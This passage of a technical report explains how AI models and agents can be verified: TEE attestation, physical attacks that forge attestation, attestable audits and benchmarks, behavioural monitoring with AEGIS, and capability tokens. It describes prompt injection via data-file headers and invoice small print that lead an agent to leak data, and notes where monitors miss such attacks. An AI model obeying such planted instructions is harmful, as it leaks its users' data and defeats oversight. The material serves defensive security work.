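Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which the main processor's TEE doesn't automatically protect. Nvidia's confidential GPUs have their own isolated mode and produce their own signed evidence. Typically, a protected virtual machine on the main processor checks this evidence and sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU before sending it the weights and the customer's text. Birkholz and colleagues call a machine with several attesting parts a composite device. A verifier has to appraise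 all the parts and confirm that they belong to the same machine, or the operator could present evidence from a GPU in another machine.

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) estimate in *VET Your Agent* that running a model locally in a TEE takes 1 to 1.3 times as long as running it without one, and note that the latest confidential GPUs can run state-of-the-art language models. Chip makers are now designing for this use. Intel (2026) advertises TDX Connect as part of "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX in favor of TDX and is adding trusted connections to other devices.

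Attestation is more convenient with TDX than with SGX, but the measurement is harder to interpret. SGX protects a region of memory that can hold a single small program. TDX and its AMD counterpart, SEV-SNP, protect an entire virtual machine, so a developer can move existing software into one with few changes. The measurements then have to cover an operating system as well, so whoever supplies the reference values has to vouch for far more code.

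Attestation can also protect the vendor. A company that licenses its model to run on a customer's machines can encrypt the weights and release the key only after the machine proves it is running software that won't copy them. Birkholz and colleagues list this among their use cases.

### Agents whose host may lie

For many agents, the host runs only the agent software, which builds a prompt, sends it to a model company's API and acts on the response. Unless the model company offers attestation, the vendor can't produce any evidence about the model. The host could also change the response before passing it on. If the assistant's vendor tells the firm that the model matched an invoice to a particular bank account, the firm has only the vendor's word that the model gave this answer.

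VET (verifiable execution traces) is a framework that treats the host as the main adversary, one that may swap the model, change the inputs or invent outputs. Grigor and colleagues mention developers who have impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain.

In VET, each agent has an Agent Identity Document (AID), which lists the agent's model, its tools and a method for checking the output of each. The agent's identifier is a hash of this document. Anyone with the document can check whether an output came from an agent set up as described, no matter who hosts the agent. Different components can use different kinds of proof. If the proof for each component is sound, the proof for the whole agent is provably sound too.

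Web Proofs are recommended for calls to a model's API. Normally, a host that calls an API over an encrypted connection holds the connection's keys, so it could later forge any transcript. In a Web Proof, the host needs a third party, called a notary, to complete the connection. The notary signs a commitment to the text without seeing it. The host can then show a customer parts of the transcript, such as the model's answer, while hiding others, such as its API password.

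Web Proofs require no changes on the model company's side, but they slow the agent down. On the first message of a conversation, the tested models took roughly 15% to 80% longer with a proof than without one. By the 32nd message, the slowdown ranged from about twofold for the slowest model to nearly eightfold for the fastest, because every request resends the whole conversation. That slowdown is large for a chat, but probably acceptable for an assistant that handles each invoice separately. A purely mathematical proof of the model's computation would remove the need for a notary, but is still far too slow. The researchers cite about 15 seconds per step for a network with 61,000 parameters, roughly a million times smaller than modern language models.

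Sending the request through a small TEE that attests to what it forwarded adds less overhead, typically 1% to 20%, but the TEE needs access to the text. The researchers tested both methods by building a trading agent that gets public market prices through such a TEE and uses Web Proofs for its calls to the model, Claude Haiku 4.5. A trading decision with a proof took 5.8 seconds on average.

VET assumes that the API provider is honest. A Web Proof can show that Anthropic's server returned a particular answer, but not which weights produced it, so the company could still substitute a cheaper model. Anyone who stole the notary's key could also sign false transcripts.

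Another weakness is that the host chooses which outputs to show the firm. It can withhold an output, or present an old one, since the proofs don't establish when they were made. It could also ask the model the same question ten times and show only the answer it prefers, with a valid proof. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe VET as a first step toward agents that are independent of their hosts.

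### The physical attacks of 2025

Evidence from a TEE proves little if someone can steal the signing key. In 2025 researchers published three attacks that use cheap equipment against server TEEs. Each requires physical access to the server so that the attacker can place a small device between the processor and its memory.

A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the WireTap attack. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that it extracts the key SGX uses to sign its evidence, using a device that costs less than $1,000 to build from second-hand electronics. The Ritual engineer's post reports that extracting the key took under 45 minutes. The team tried the attack on four blockchain networks that rely on TEEs. They used forged evidence to join the test version of one, Secret Network, and received the secret from which it derives its encryption keys.

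Researchers at KU Leuven and two British universities developed Battering RAM, an even cheaper attack. KU Leuven says the device costs under 50 euros. SecurityWeek reports that the attack breaks both Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP. Against Intel, both attacks were specific to servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

TEE.fail, by the WireTap team, removed that limit in October 2025. It works on servers with DDR5, the current type of memory, and affects SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *Poster* that they extracted a signing key from an Intel machine with every security update installed. An attacker with such a key can sign evidence for any software without using a TEE. The researchers also got a TDX report with nonsensical measurements accepted at Intel's highest trust level.

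The attack also undermines confidential GPUs, though the researchers didn't break into one. They forged the evidence for the main processor and presented genuine evidence from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own. Attackers can therefore pass Nvidia's checks while running AI workloads "without any TEE protections", as the researchers wrote on their website (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). A firm that relied on this check to protect its invoices could be sending them to an unprotected server.

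Intel and AMD don't regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. The companies designed server TEEs for data centers, assuming that the operator keeps intruders away from the machines. That assumption is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company. But as Chuang and colleagues point out, the purpose of using TEEs in many applications is to avoid having to trust the operator, the one party that always has physical access.

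A fix for existing machines is unlikely because the weakness is in the circuits that encrypt the memory. Intel gave up some of its earlier chips' protections so that server TEEs could protect up to a terabyte instead of 512 megabytes, and it has told the researchers that an update can't change this. If the flaw were in a TEE's firmware, Intel could release an update, and relying parties could then use attestation to check that a machine had it, as Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes.

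A newer attack suggests that the problem is wider than one design choice. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed *DDRop* (2026), an attack that uses a small, low-cost device on DDR5 servers and can make a protected virtual machine on Intel or AMD processors keep using old data as if it were current. On TDX, they also used the device to forge attestation evidence. The encryption on these servers keeps memory secret, but the processor can't verify that the data it reads back is the latest version. TEE.fail only read memory traffic, whereas DDRop interferes with it, so encryption that merely hid the data better would not stop DDRop.

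### Who operates the machine

An attacker can use these techniques without breaking into a data center. He can buy a server, extract its signing key at home, and sign evidence for whatever software a relying party requires. The verifier will find a genuine key that the chip maker endorsed, so a network that admits any machine with valid evidence will admit his. The WireTap researchers therefore recommended "not allowing arbitrary entities to join as trusted nodes" and requiring separate permission.

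Birkholz and colleagues had anticipated the problem in 2023. They noted that physical possession of a device makes several attacks possible, so a verifier may want to trust only specific devices, such as those on its own premises. They also gave a simpler reason not to rely on the chip maker's endorsement alone. A company that checks laptops before letting them onto its network wants to admit only the ones it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer.

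Most responses to the attacks have followed this advice. According to the Ritual engineer's post, every TEE network that published a response either already restricted who could operate a machine or began doing so afterward. Chuang and colleagues describe two kinds of control. A relying party can require evidence that the machine is in a secure data center, or keep a list of individual processors known to be in safe places.

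Cloud companies differ in how much they help with this. Amazon signs the evidence for its Nitro system, so a valid signature shows that the software is running at Amazon. However, Nitro doesn't encrypt memory or protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. Microsoft adds a signature that ties a protected virtual machine to its Azure cloud. For ordinary virtual machines protected by TDX or SEV-SNP, the post found no statement from Google tying the machine to its cloud, so someone could run Google's published firmware on a computer in a basement and produce evidence that looks exactly like evidence from a Google data center. Google is reportedly working on a remedy.

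Intel has proposed a general solution. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft that Intel engineers submitted to the IETF in July, specifies a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. A verifier could check this statement alongside the usual evidence. Any hosting company could issue such statements, so smaller ones could compete with the large clouds. The software had not yet shipped when the Ritual engineer wrote. In a separate project called Proof of Cloud, people inspect machines and vouch for their location, which avoids relying on the operator's word but requires someone to visit every machine.

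A verifier can learn from a statement of ownership whom it is trusting, but not how well the owner guards the machine. Large cloud companies have armed guards and biometric locks, and an employee who attached a device to a running server would probably leave traces. A government order may be harder to notice. The post points out that a US authority can demand records from a cloud company and forbid it to tell the customer. Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, has argued that it is a mistake to try to avoid trusting the host, and that the real benefit of TEEs is to make it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over customer data.

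The firm therefore still has to trust some parties by identity. It needs a short list of chip makers and of hosts that it trusts to protect their hardware, but the assistant's vendor doesn't have to be on it. An unknown vendor can rent a server from a listed host and attest to its software there, just as a well-known vendor would. If the vendor runs the assistant on a machine in its own office, though, the same evidence should count for much less, because the firm would be relying on the vendor not to tamper with the hardware.

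## How software can be certified to have a property

A TEE's evidence identifies a program by its hash but doesn't show whether the program deletes invoices within 24 hours, so someone has to connect the hash to that property. Sadeghi and Stüble's 2004 paper *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* described several ways to do this for personal computers. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry alliance, had designed a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The chip recorded hashes of the software a computer loaded as it started, and could sign them for a remote party such as a seller of digital content.

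Sadeghi and Stüble called this record the computer's configuration. They argued that the party asking for it almost always wants it only to find out whether the computer has certain properties.

### Objections to attesting configurations

A relying party that judges computers by their configurations would in theory have to examine every operating system at every patch level. Chen, Landfermann and colleagues added in *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (2006) that the number of configurations grows exponentially with the number of patches, compiler options and software versions. For example, 20 optional patches allow over a million combinations.

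Nobody can examine that many configurations, so the relying party will probably accept a few common ones and reject the rest. A customer who runs Linux could lose access to a service even if Linux is just as secure. Sadeghi and Stüble worried that large software vendors and content providers might agree to exclude their rivals in this way.

The TPM can "seal" data so that the computer can decrypt it only in a specified configuration. If the owner installs a security patch, the configuration changes and the data becomes inaccessible. A software company could also seal documents to its own program so that competing programs can't open them.

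Finally, a signed configuration discloses the computer's exact setup to anyone who might want to attack it.

Sadeghi and Stüble wanted computers to attest to their properties instead, and listed eight requirements for an ideal mechanism:

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Security | The mechanism attests only to certified configurations |
| Accountability | Others can detect misbehavior by whoever certifies them |
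| Revocability | The certifier can withdraw trust, for example from a broken TPM |
| Non-discrimination | Relying parties can't see configurations or favor some of them |
| Unlinkability | Relying parties can't tell that two sessions involve the same computer |
| Availability | Sealed data stays accessible after a change that preserves the properties |
| Privacy | Users control which properties their computers attest to |
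| Reduced complexity | The additions to the hardware are simple and cheap |

Non-discrimination is hard to guarantee, because a relying party that can't see configurations could still demand a property that a rival's product lacks. In one design, Sadeghi and Stüble wanted the certifier to keep its list of qualifying configurations secret to prevent this. Secrecy would also stop a firm from excluding a product for a reason that no certified property covers, such as who trained the model inside it. But it makes the certifier less accountable, because outsiders can't check its judgment if they don't know what it has approved.

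The ideal mechanism would also automatically determine which properties a configuration has. Sadeghi and Stüble conceded that this is "difficult, if not impossible" in practice, but hoped that proof-carrying code, which comes with a mathematical proof that a computer can check, would eventually make it possible for some properties. Someone would first have to define those properties formally, and in 2004 even the content providers who wanted guarantees could not do that.

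### Certificates that hide the configuration

The practical alternative was a third party that both sides trust. This certifier examines a configuration *C* and, if it provides property *P*, signs a certificate with its private key *s*:

cert = Sign(*s*; *C*, *P*)

In the simplest design, the TPM receives this certificate, the property the relying party demands, and a nonce. It checks that the certificate is genuine, that it names the demanded property, and that *C* is the computer's current configuration. If so, the TPM signs a statement that the computer has the property. The relying party never sees *C*. After an update, the computer's owner needs a certificate for the new configuration, but the relying party doesn't have to change anything.

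The property has then been audited, and attestation links the audit to a particular computer. The audit can still be wrong. If someone discovers a bug that undermines a certified property, relying parties need to learn that they can no longer trust the certificate. Sadeghi and Stüble considered giving certificates short validity periods, which they called simple but unsatisfying. Chen and colleagues noted in 2006 that certifiers are usually liable only for intentional misbehavior, so a firm may have no claim against one that overlooked a flaw.

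Their 2006 protocol lets a computer prove that it has a suitable certificate without showing it. The certifier publishes its certificates and can then go offline. Let *c* be the computer's configuration, written as a number, and let *g*, *h* and *p* be public numbers. The protocol works roughly as follows:

1. The relying party sends a nonce.
2. The TPM picks a random number *r* and computes *K* = *g*ᶜ*h*ʳ mod *p*. It signs *K* together with the nonce, and gives *r* to the computer's software.
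3. The software proves that it has a certificate which links the number hidden in *K* to the demanded property. The proof is a zero-knowledge proof, meaning that it reveals nothing else.
4. The relying party checks the TPM's signature and the proof.

*K* is called a commitment. Because *r* is random, *K* reveals nothing about *c*, but the software can't later substitute a different configuration for *c*. The software can also prove that *c* differs from every configuration on a list of revoked ones, without revealing *c*.

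Two years later, Chen, Löhr and colleagues, in *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party* (2008), removed the certifier. The two sides first agree on a list of configurations that they both consider acceptable. The TPM signs a commitment *K* as before. For each configuration *d* on the list, both sides then compute

*y* = *K* / *g*ᵈ = *g*ᶜ⁻ᵈ*h*ʳ mod *p*

If *d* is the computer's own configuration, *g*ᶜ⁻ᵈ equals 1, so *y* = *h*ʳ. The software knows *r*, which is the private key for this *y*. It doesn't have a private key for any of the other values, and if *c* is not on the list, it has none. The software makes a ring signature, which proves that the signer has the private key for one of several public keys but hides which one. This convinces the relying party that the configuration is on the list.

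A short list gives little privacy, since a relying party can guess the configuration correctly half the time from a list of two. The relying party could also repeat the protocol with different lists and see which configurations the lists have in common. Chen, Löhr and colleagues therefore recommended that computers refuse short lists and guard against repeated queries.

Their protocol also leaves the two parties to decide which configurations have the property. The researchers acknowledged that this may be unrealistic for some applications and that the parties might still rely on outside experts. They listed how to determine meaningful properties as future work.

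### Auditing code that the vendor keeps secret

These protocols hide which approved configuration a computer has, but someone must still inspect every configuration on the list. That is a problem for an AI vendor that won't show its code to outsiders. A customer who attests such a vendor's product learns only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE" (Imamura 2026, *Attestable Audit*). For everything else, the customer has to trust the vendor that supplied the expected digest.

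The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a zero-knowledge proof can show that secret code is safe, but a customer can't tell from the proof alone whether the agent they are dealing with runs that code.

Imamura's solution, published in October 2026, is to have software do the audit inside a TEE. It builds on a 2025 proposal by Hugenroth and colleagues for attestable builds, in which a TEE turns source code into a finished program and signs a record of what went in and what came out. For version 4.2 of the invoice assistant, the process would go like this:

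1. The vendor gives the source code and build settings to a build program in a TEE, and gets back the finished assistant and a build certificate.
2. The vendor gives the same source code and build settings to an audit program in a TEE. The program runs a set of automated checks and produces an audit certificate.
3. The vendor deploys the finished assistant and sends both certificates to the firm's verifier.
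4. The running assistant attests to its measurement in the usual way.
5. The verifier checks all the signatures and compares the hashes.

The relevant contents of the evidence are:

| Evidence | Contents |
|---|---|
| Build certificate | Hash of the source code, *h*; hash of the build settings, *b*; measurement of the finished program, *m*₁ |
| Audit certificate | Hash of the source code, *h*′; hash of the build settings, *b*′; the settings and verdicts of the audit |
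| Attestation by the running assistant | Measurement, *m*₂ |

The verifier accepts the chain if *m*₂ = *m*₁, *h* = *h*′ and *b* = *b*′. These matches show that the running program came from the audited source code. The verifier receives the hashes, the audit's settings and the verdicts, but not the source code or the finished program.

Suppose the vendor submits a clean version for audit, then changes the retention period in the code from 24 hours to 94 and builds the product from the changed code. The source code hash in the new build certificate will differ from the one in the audit certificate. If the vendor presents the clean version's build certificate instead, *m*₁ won't match the measurement of the running assistant.

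The build and audit programs must be open to inspection so that the verifier can calculate their expected measurements independently. Otherwise, the firm would have to trust whoever supplied those measurements. A backdoor in the compiler would also defeat the scheme, since all the hashes would still match.

The older certificates prove only that a certifier signed something, which it could have done without inspecting anything. Imamura's audit certificate proves that a specific audit program ran on the code. The strength of the verdict depends on the audit program. A formal proof establishes a theorem under stated assumptions, whereas fuzzing runs the code on many unusual inputs and shows only that none of them made it fail.

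So far, the prototype is much simpler than the design. It only issues an audit certificate, and doesn't include the attestable build or the verifier's checks. It runs in an Intel SGX enclave on a Microsoft Azure machine, where it checks a Python script's syntax and scans the script with Bandit, a tool that looks for security flaws. It then puts the script's hash and the results into signed evidence. A Bandit scan might find a careless use of passwords, but it wouldn't establish that an assistant deletes invoices on time.

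An audit of the source code can also miss libraries that the assistant loads at run time, so the platform has to attest to those separately. Because TEEs are vulnerable to cheap physical attacks, Imamura recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud company, host the build and audit programs so that the vendor can't access the hardware and forge certificates.

A vendor may run many audits and show only the favorable certificates, so a verdict does not mean "no audit ever failed", as Imamura warns. This matters most for audits with random outcomes, such as a code review by an AI model. Suppose the reviewer misses a certain backdoor one time in ten. If the vendor runs the review 20 times, the chance that at least one report misses the backdoor is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

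Imamura proposes that relying parties specify the audit settings they require instead of accepting whatever verdicts the vendor presents. This prevents the vendor from choosing a lenient audit, but the vendor could still repeat the required audit until the software passes. The relying party could reduce that risk by also fixing the random seed, or by requiring the vendor to register each run publicly before it starts.

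### Safety benchmarks inside a TEE

An audit can cover a model's weights as well as source code. Such an audit might be a benchmark, a standard set of test questions with a score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs AI safety benchmarks in a TEE. The model's developer and the auditor each send encrypted material to the TEE, so the auditor can't copy the weights and the developer can't see the test questions and train the model on them. The TEE runs the benchmark and publishes a signed record that links the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.

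A customer can later use the same model in a TEE, where each answer comes with evidence that the model with that score produced it. If an answer is harmful, the customer could show this evidence to a regulator to demonstrate that the audit missed something.

The researchers tested a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They used 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks, which measured exam-style question answering (MMLU), summarization, and toxic responses (ToxicChat). For comparison, they ran the compressed model on ordinary processors without a TEE, and a 16-bit version on a GPU:

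| | TEE | Ordinary processor, 4 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By the prices in the paper's table, running the benchmarks in the TEE costs about 48 times as much as running them on a GPU. Most of the difference comes from doing without a GPU. Running them on an ordinary processor outside the TEE costs 21.7 times as much as on a GPU, which is the paper's headline figure, and using the TEE roughly doubles that cost.

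The audit scores may also differ from those of the deployed model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could have the compressed model audited and deploy the full one, treating the audit as an approximation. In their test, the two versions' scores differed by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU.

Chance also affects the results. A third run of the compressed model, on an ordinary eight-core processor, gave a toxicity rate of 1.7%, and the researchers attribute such differences to the model choosing its words by random sampling. With 500 prompts, a measured rate of 2.4% is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 4%. The signed record proves that a run produced the score, but the developer can repeat the test and publish the best result. The record also doesn't show whether a good score predicts how the model behaves in use.

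Newer hardware has removed much of the overhead. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) report that their system, which uses Intel TDX with an Nvidia H100 GPU, adds less than 11% overhead for common operations. The system can also produce evidence about how a developer made a model, for example that they fine-tuned it from another model on a particular dataset. Training programs usually read such datasets in random order from storage outside the TEE, where someone could alter them. An ordinary running hash would depend on the order, so the system uses one that doesn't and updates it as it reads each record.

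Zero-knowledge proofs could prove what a model output without a TEE, and so without trusting a chip maker. In March 2026, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) still described such proofs as "prohibitive", but their cost has fallen quickly. In November, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved that a 32-billion-parameter model had correctly processed 4,096 tokens. The proof took 92.5 seconds on one GPU, 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself, and cost 6.4 cents. Proving 500 such requests at that price would cost $32. Solberg's proofs do not fully hide the weights, so they suit models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve does hide them. Solberg reports that it handles about 111 tokens per second on one GPU for a 400-billion-parameter model, though by default each proof checks only one output token per 1,024-token window. *zkLLMPoT*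 (2026) is designed for audits and proves how well a model does on inputs that the auditor chooses. The developer commits to the weights once and can reuse the commitment in later audits. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list its proving time for a 512-token input to a 13-billion-parameter model as 131 seconds, which is the sum of separate measurements of the main operations. At that rate, 500 inputs would take about 18 hours on one GPU. Proving an entire software build or a long fuzzing campaign is still impractical, according to Imamura.

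### When the software or its surroundings change

Each of these certificates covers a particular version, so each release needs new ones. The vendor can produce them automatically, which is easier than arranging another human review. An unchanged version also needs new certificates if the chip maker withdraws trust in the TEE firmware that signed the old ones. The vendor then has to repeat the build and the audit on updated firmware. If the new build differs even slightly from the old one, the vendor also has to redeploy the assistant.

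Some agents change without a new release. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) cites systems that revise their own prompts, memory and skills as they work. Their names and credentials stay the same, but last month's test results may no longer apply to them.

A certificate can also lose its relevance when nothing about the agent has changed. Shajari distinguishes between evidence that is valid and evidence that is applicable. A test result is valid if it is authentic and still in force. It is applicable if the present circumstances satisfy the assumptions behind the test. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if both hold:

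Valid(*e*, *t*) ∧ Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)

Here *X*ₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Suppose an auditor tested the invoice assistant on invoices in English, and the firm then starts buying from suppliers in Poland. The audit report is still valid, but it doesn't apply to the Polish invoices. An expiry date wouldn't help, because the firm could start buying from Poland the day after the audit.

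Shajari's main example is an agent that trades securities. Its owner has evidence that it trades well under certain assumptions about how much prices move and how easily it can find buyers. A severe market disruption breaks those assumptions. The agent's model, strategy and credentials haven't changed, but the evidence no longer justifies letting it trade freely. The authorization system could then lower its trading limits, require human approval, or restrict it to making recommendations. The system can restore the agent's authority, up to a ceiling the owner has set, if new evidence supports doing so.

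The agent may already have orders waiting when its authority changes. Shajari therefore gives each state of the agent's authority a number, called an epoch, and records the current epoch in every approval. Suppose the system approves an order in epoch 41 and puts it in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. A program that relied on the earlier approval would send the order anyway. In Shajari's design, a checkpoint just before the broker rejects the order because it was approved in epoch 41. The agent can submit the order again, but the order has to pass all the checks for epoch 42.

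In this example, the firm's policy produced a different limit because the evidence had changed, even though nobody had edited the policy. A system that rechecks approvals only when someone changes a rule or revokes a permission would have kept the old limit.

Shajari tested the design only for trading, with a simulated broker. It works only if the system detects that circumstances have changed, and if every order must pass the checkpoint to reach the broker. The hardest part may be deciding when evidence applies. An auditor would have to state a test's assumptions precisely enough for software to check them, and could easily leave out one that seemed too obvious to mention, such as the language of the invoices.

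### Checking what an agent does

A relying party can also watch what the agent does and compare that with what it is supposed to do. Li, Niu and colleagues call this behavioral attestation in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026). They developed it for AI agents on scientific computing clusters, where many research groups share machines and storage.

An attacker can hijack an agent, for example by hiding instructions in the header of a data file. The hijacked agent still has its user's valid credentials and permissions, and it may still be running exactly the software that an auditor certified. The cluster has to allow the agent's encrypted connection to its model provider, so the agent can leak data through that connection.

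The AEGIS system gives each agent a profile of permitted behavior based on its task. The profile covers which files the agent may open, which addresses it may contact, which tools it may run, how much data it may send and which other agents it may share data with. A monitor in the operating system records what the agent does and signs a report every second. A central program compares each report with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, the program can slow the agent down, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it, or shut it down and revoke its credentials.

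AEGIS was tested against four kinds of attack, three times each. In three kinds, the malicious instructions came from shared research data, temporary files left by another user's job, or a compromised tool. In the fourth, several agents worked together to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected every attack, typically within about half a second, and raised no alerts during 42 legitimate actions in six workflows.

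These tests are small. With no false alarms in 42 actions, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%, which would be too high for an agent that performs thousands of actions a day. In a separate experiment with recorded attacks, disabling any one of four specialized checks let one attack through. One of the four, which looks for known phrases from malicious instructions, is off by default. A policy based only on file paths caught none of the attacks.

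The cluster's operator controls the machines, so it can install the monitor itself. A firm could do the same if it ran the invoice assistant on its own computers. If the assistant ran on the vendor's server, the vendor would have to run the monitor, and the firm would need evidence that the vendor hadn't tampered with it.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on the quality of the profile, because actions the profile doesn't mention cause no alert. AEGIS also acts only after a violation has happened. Before it detected the attacks, the agents had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes, which is not much scientific data but would be enough for a password or a supplier's bank details.

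## Limiting what a system can reach

A monitor like AEGIS stops an agent only after it has broken a rule. A relying party can prevent many violations through scoping, which means limiting the data, tools and amounts a system can access, and for how long. Scoping is an enforced property if the relying party's own systems impose the limits.

### Access lists and capabilities

Most computer systems keep an access control list for each resource that records what each user may do with it. When a request arrives, the system identifies the sender and checks the list. The alternative is a capability, a token that names a resource and the rights to it. The system checks the token and doesn't need to know who is presenting it.

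The word "capability" dates from 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*, when Dennis and Van Horn of MIT used it in a design for computers that ran many people's programs at once. Each computation had a list of capabilities, each of which pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specified what the computation could do with it, such as read it but not change it. A program referred to a segment by its position in this list, so it could not address a segment that wasn't listed.

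Both methods can record the same permissions. Suppose a firm has these:

| | Invoices folder | Contracts folder | Payment system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice assistant | read | | pay |
| Bookkeeper | read, write | | pay |
| Lawyer | | read, write | |

An access control list is one column of this table, and a list of capabilities is one row. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) rejects the common view that the two are equivalent, because the table omits how programs refer to resources and how permissions change.

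With an access list, a program sends a name, such as "Contracts folder", and the system looks separately for a matching permission. A capability combines the name and the permission. An access list also has to identify its users, so administrators prefer a small, stable set, typically one account per person. Capability systems can treat every running copy of a program as a separate user, which suits agents because some exist for only seconds. *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), a survey for the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), concludes that setting up an account for each agent doesn't scale.

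Miller and colleagues argued that in most capability systems, a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has a capability to contact. They were replying to critics who had objected that a program could pass its access to anyone. A firm that doesn't want its assistant to share access with another program can withhold the means of reaching that program.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, could write debugging output to a file that the user named. The operators also let the compiler write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler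 overwrote the records.

The compiler had permission to write to that file, though the user presumably did not. It had two sources of authority, the user and its own license, and no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some programs needed more than two. The rules for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

In Hardy's solution, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user who can't write to the billing file has no capability for that file to pass on. The compiler has a separate capability for the statistics file and must specify which of the two it is using.

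Ambient authority is access that a program can use for any request solely because of its identity. Suppose the firm gives its invoice assistant an ordinary account that can open every mail folder and pay anyone. A malicious invoice arrives with small print telling the assistant to open the Contracts folder and send its contents to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, the mail server will open the folder because the request comes from the right account and has a valid signature. The assistant's account thus provides the authority to open a folder that the attacker chose.

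If the assistant has only a capability for the Invoices folder, the attack fails. Naming the Contracts folder in the small print doesn't give the assistant access to it, and the attacker has no capability for that folder to include.

The compiler analogy is imperfect because an invoice is supposed to influence whom the assistant pays. If the assistant can pay any of 400 listed suppliers, an invoice from one of them could trick it into paying another. Zagidulin and Caballero note that the broader the set of resources a capability covers, the weaker its protection. The firm could instead issue a separate capability for each purchase order, which would permit payment of that order's amount to that order's supplier.

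### Building a token

In Dennis and Van Horn's design, the computer kept the list of capabilities, so programs couldn't forge them. On a network, a token passes through machines that the issuer doesn't control, so it needs cryptographic protection. One widely known design is the macaroon, which is similar to the cookies that websites use but more restrictive. In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) built it from HMACs, which are hashes computed from a message and a secret key, so only someone with the key can produce the right value.

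Suppose the firm puts a gateway in front of its mail server and payment system. The gateway has a secret key, *K*. To make a token for the invoice assistant, it starts with a random identifier, *id*, and adds restrictions, called caveats, one at a time:

| Content | Value |
|---|---|
| Identifier: *id* | *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*) |
| *c*₁: mail requests may only read the Invoices folder | *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁) |
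| *c*₂: payments may go only to payees on the firm's list | *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂) |
| *c*₃: each payment may be at most $5,000 | *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, *c*₃) |
| *c*₄: the token expires at 6 p.m. today | *s*₄ = HMAC(*s*₃, *c*₄) |

Each value is the key for the next one. The assistant receives the identifier, the four caveats and *s*₄, but none of the earlier values. When the assistant makes a request, the gateway recomputes the chain from *K* and compares the result with *s*₄. If they match, the gateway checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

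Anyone who has the token can narrow it without contacting the gateway. To restrict it to payments of at most $1,000, the assistant writes that limit as *c*₅ and computes *s*₅ = HMAC(*s*₄, *c*₅).

The assistant can't widen what the token allows. To remove the expiry caveat, it would need *s*₃, which it never received and can't work out from *s*₄. Changing $5,000 to $50,000 in *c*₃ would change *s*₃ and *s*₄, and the assistant can't compute the new values without *s*₂. It could add a caveat allowing payments of up to $50,000, but the $5,000 caveat would still apply. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) gives precise definitions of the security that such schemes should provide.

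To enforce a cumulative limit, the gateway can keep a running total under the token's identifier. Every narrowed copy of the token has the same identifier, so splitting the work among several agents wouldn't get around the limit.

A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service. The firm might require proof that nobody has revoked the token or that an employee has approved the payment.

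The basic macaroon has two drawbacks. Only the gateway can verify it, because only the gateway has *K*, and anyone who copies it can use it unless a caveat ties it to something like a network address. Zagidulin and Caballero consider such tokens dangerous for agents. Tokens tend to end up in logs and in the text a model processes, and a clever prompt may get the model to reveal one. They recommend using tokens that work only with a private key and keeping that key in a conventional program outside the agent.

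### One delegation to a subagent

Suppose the assistant finds a $430 invoice from Northgate Paper and starts a subagent to deal with it. The assistant adds five caveats to its token: the subagent may read only this message, pay only Northgate, pay at most $430, make only one payment, and act only within the next ten minutes. The subagent receives this narrowed token, which ends in *s*₉, instead of the assistant's own.

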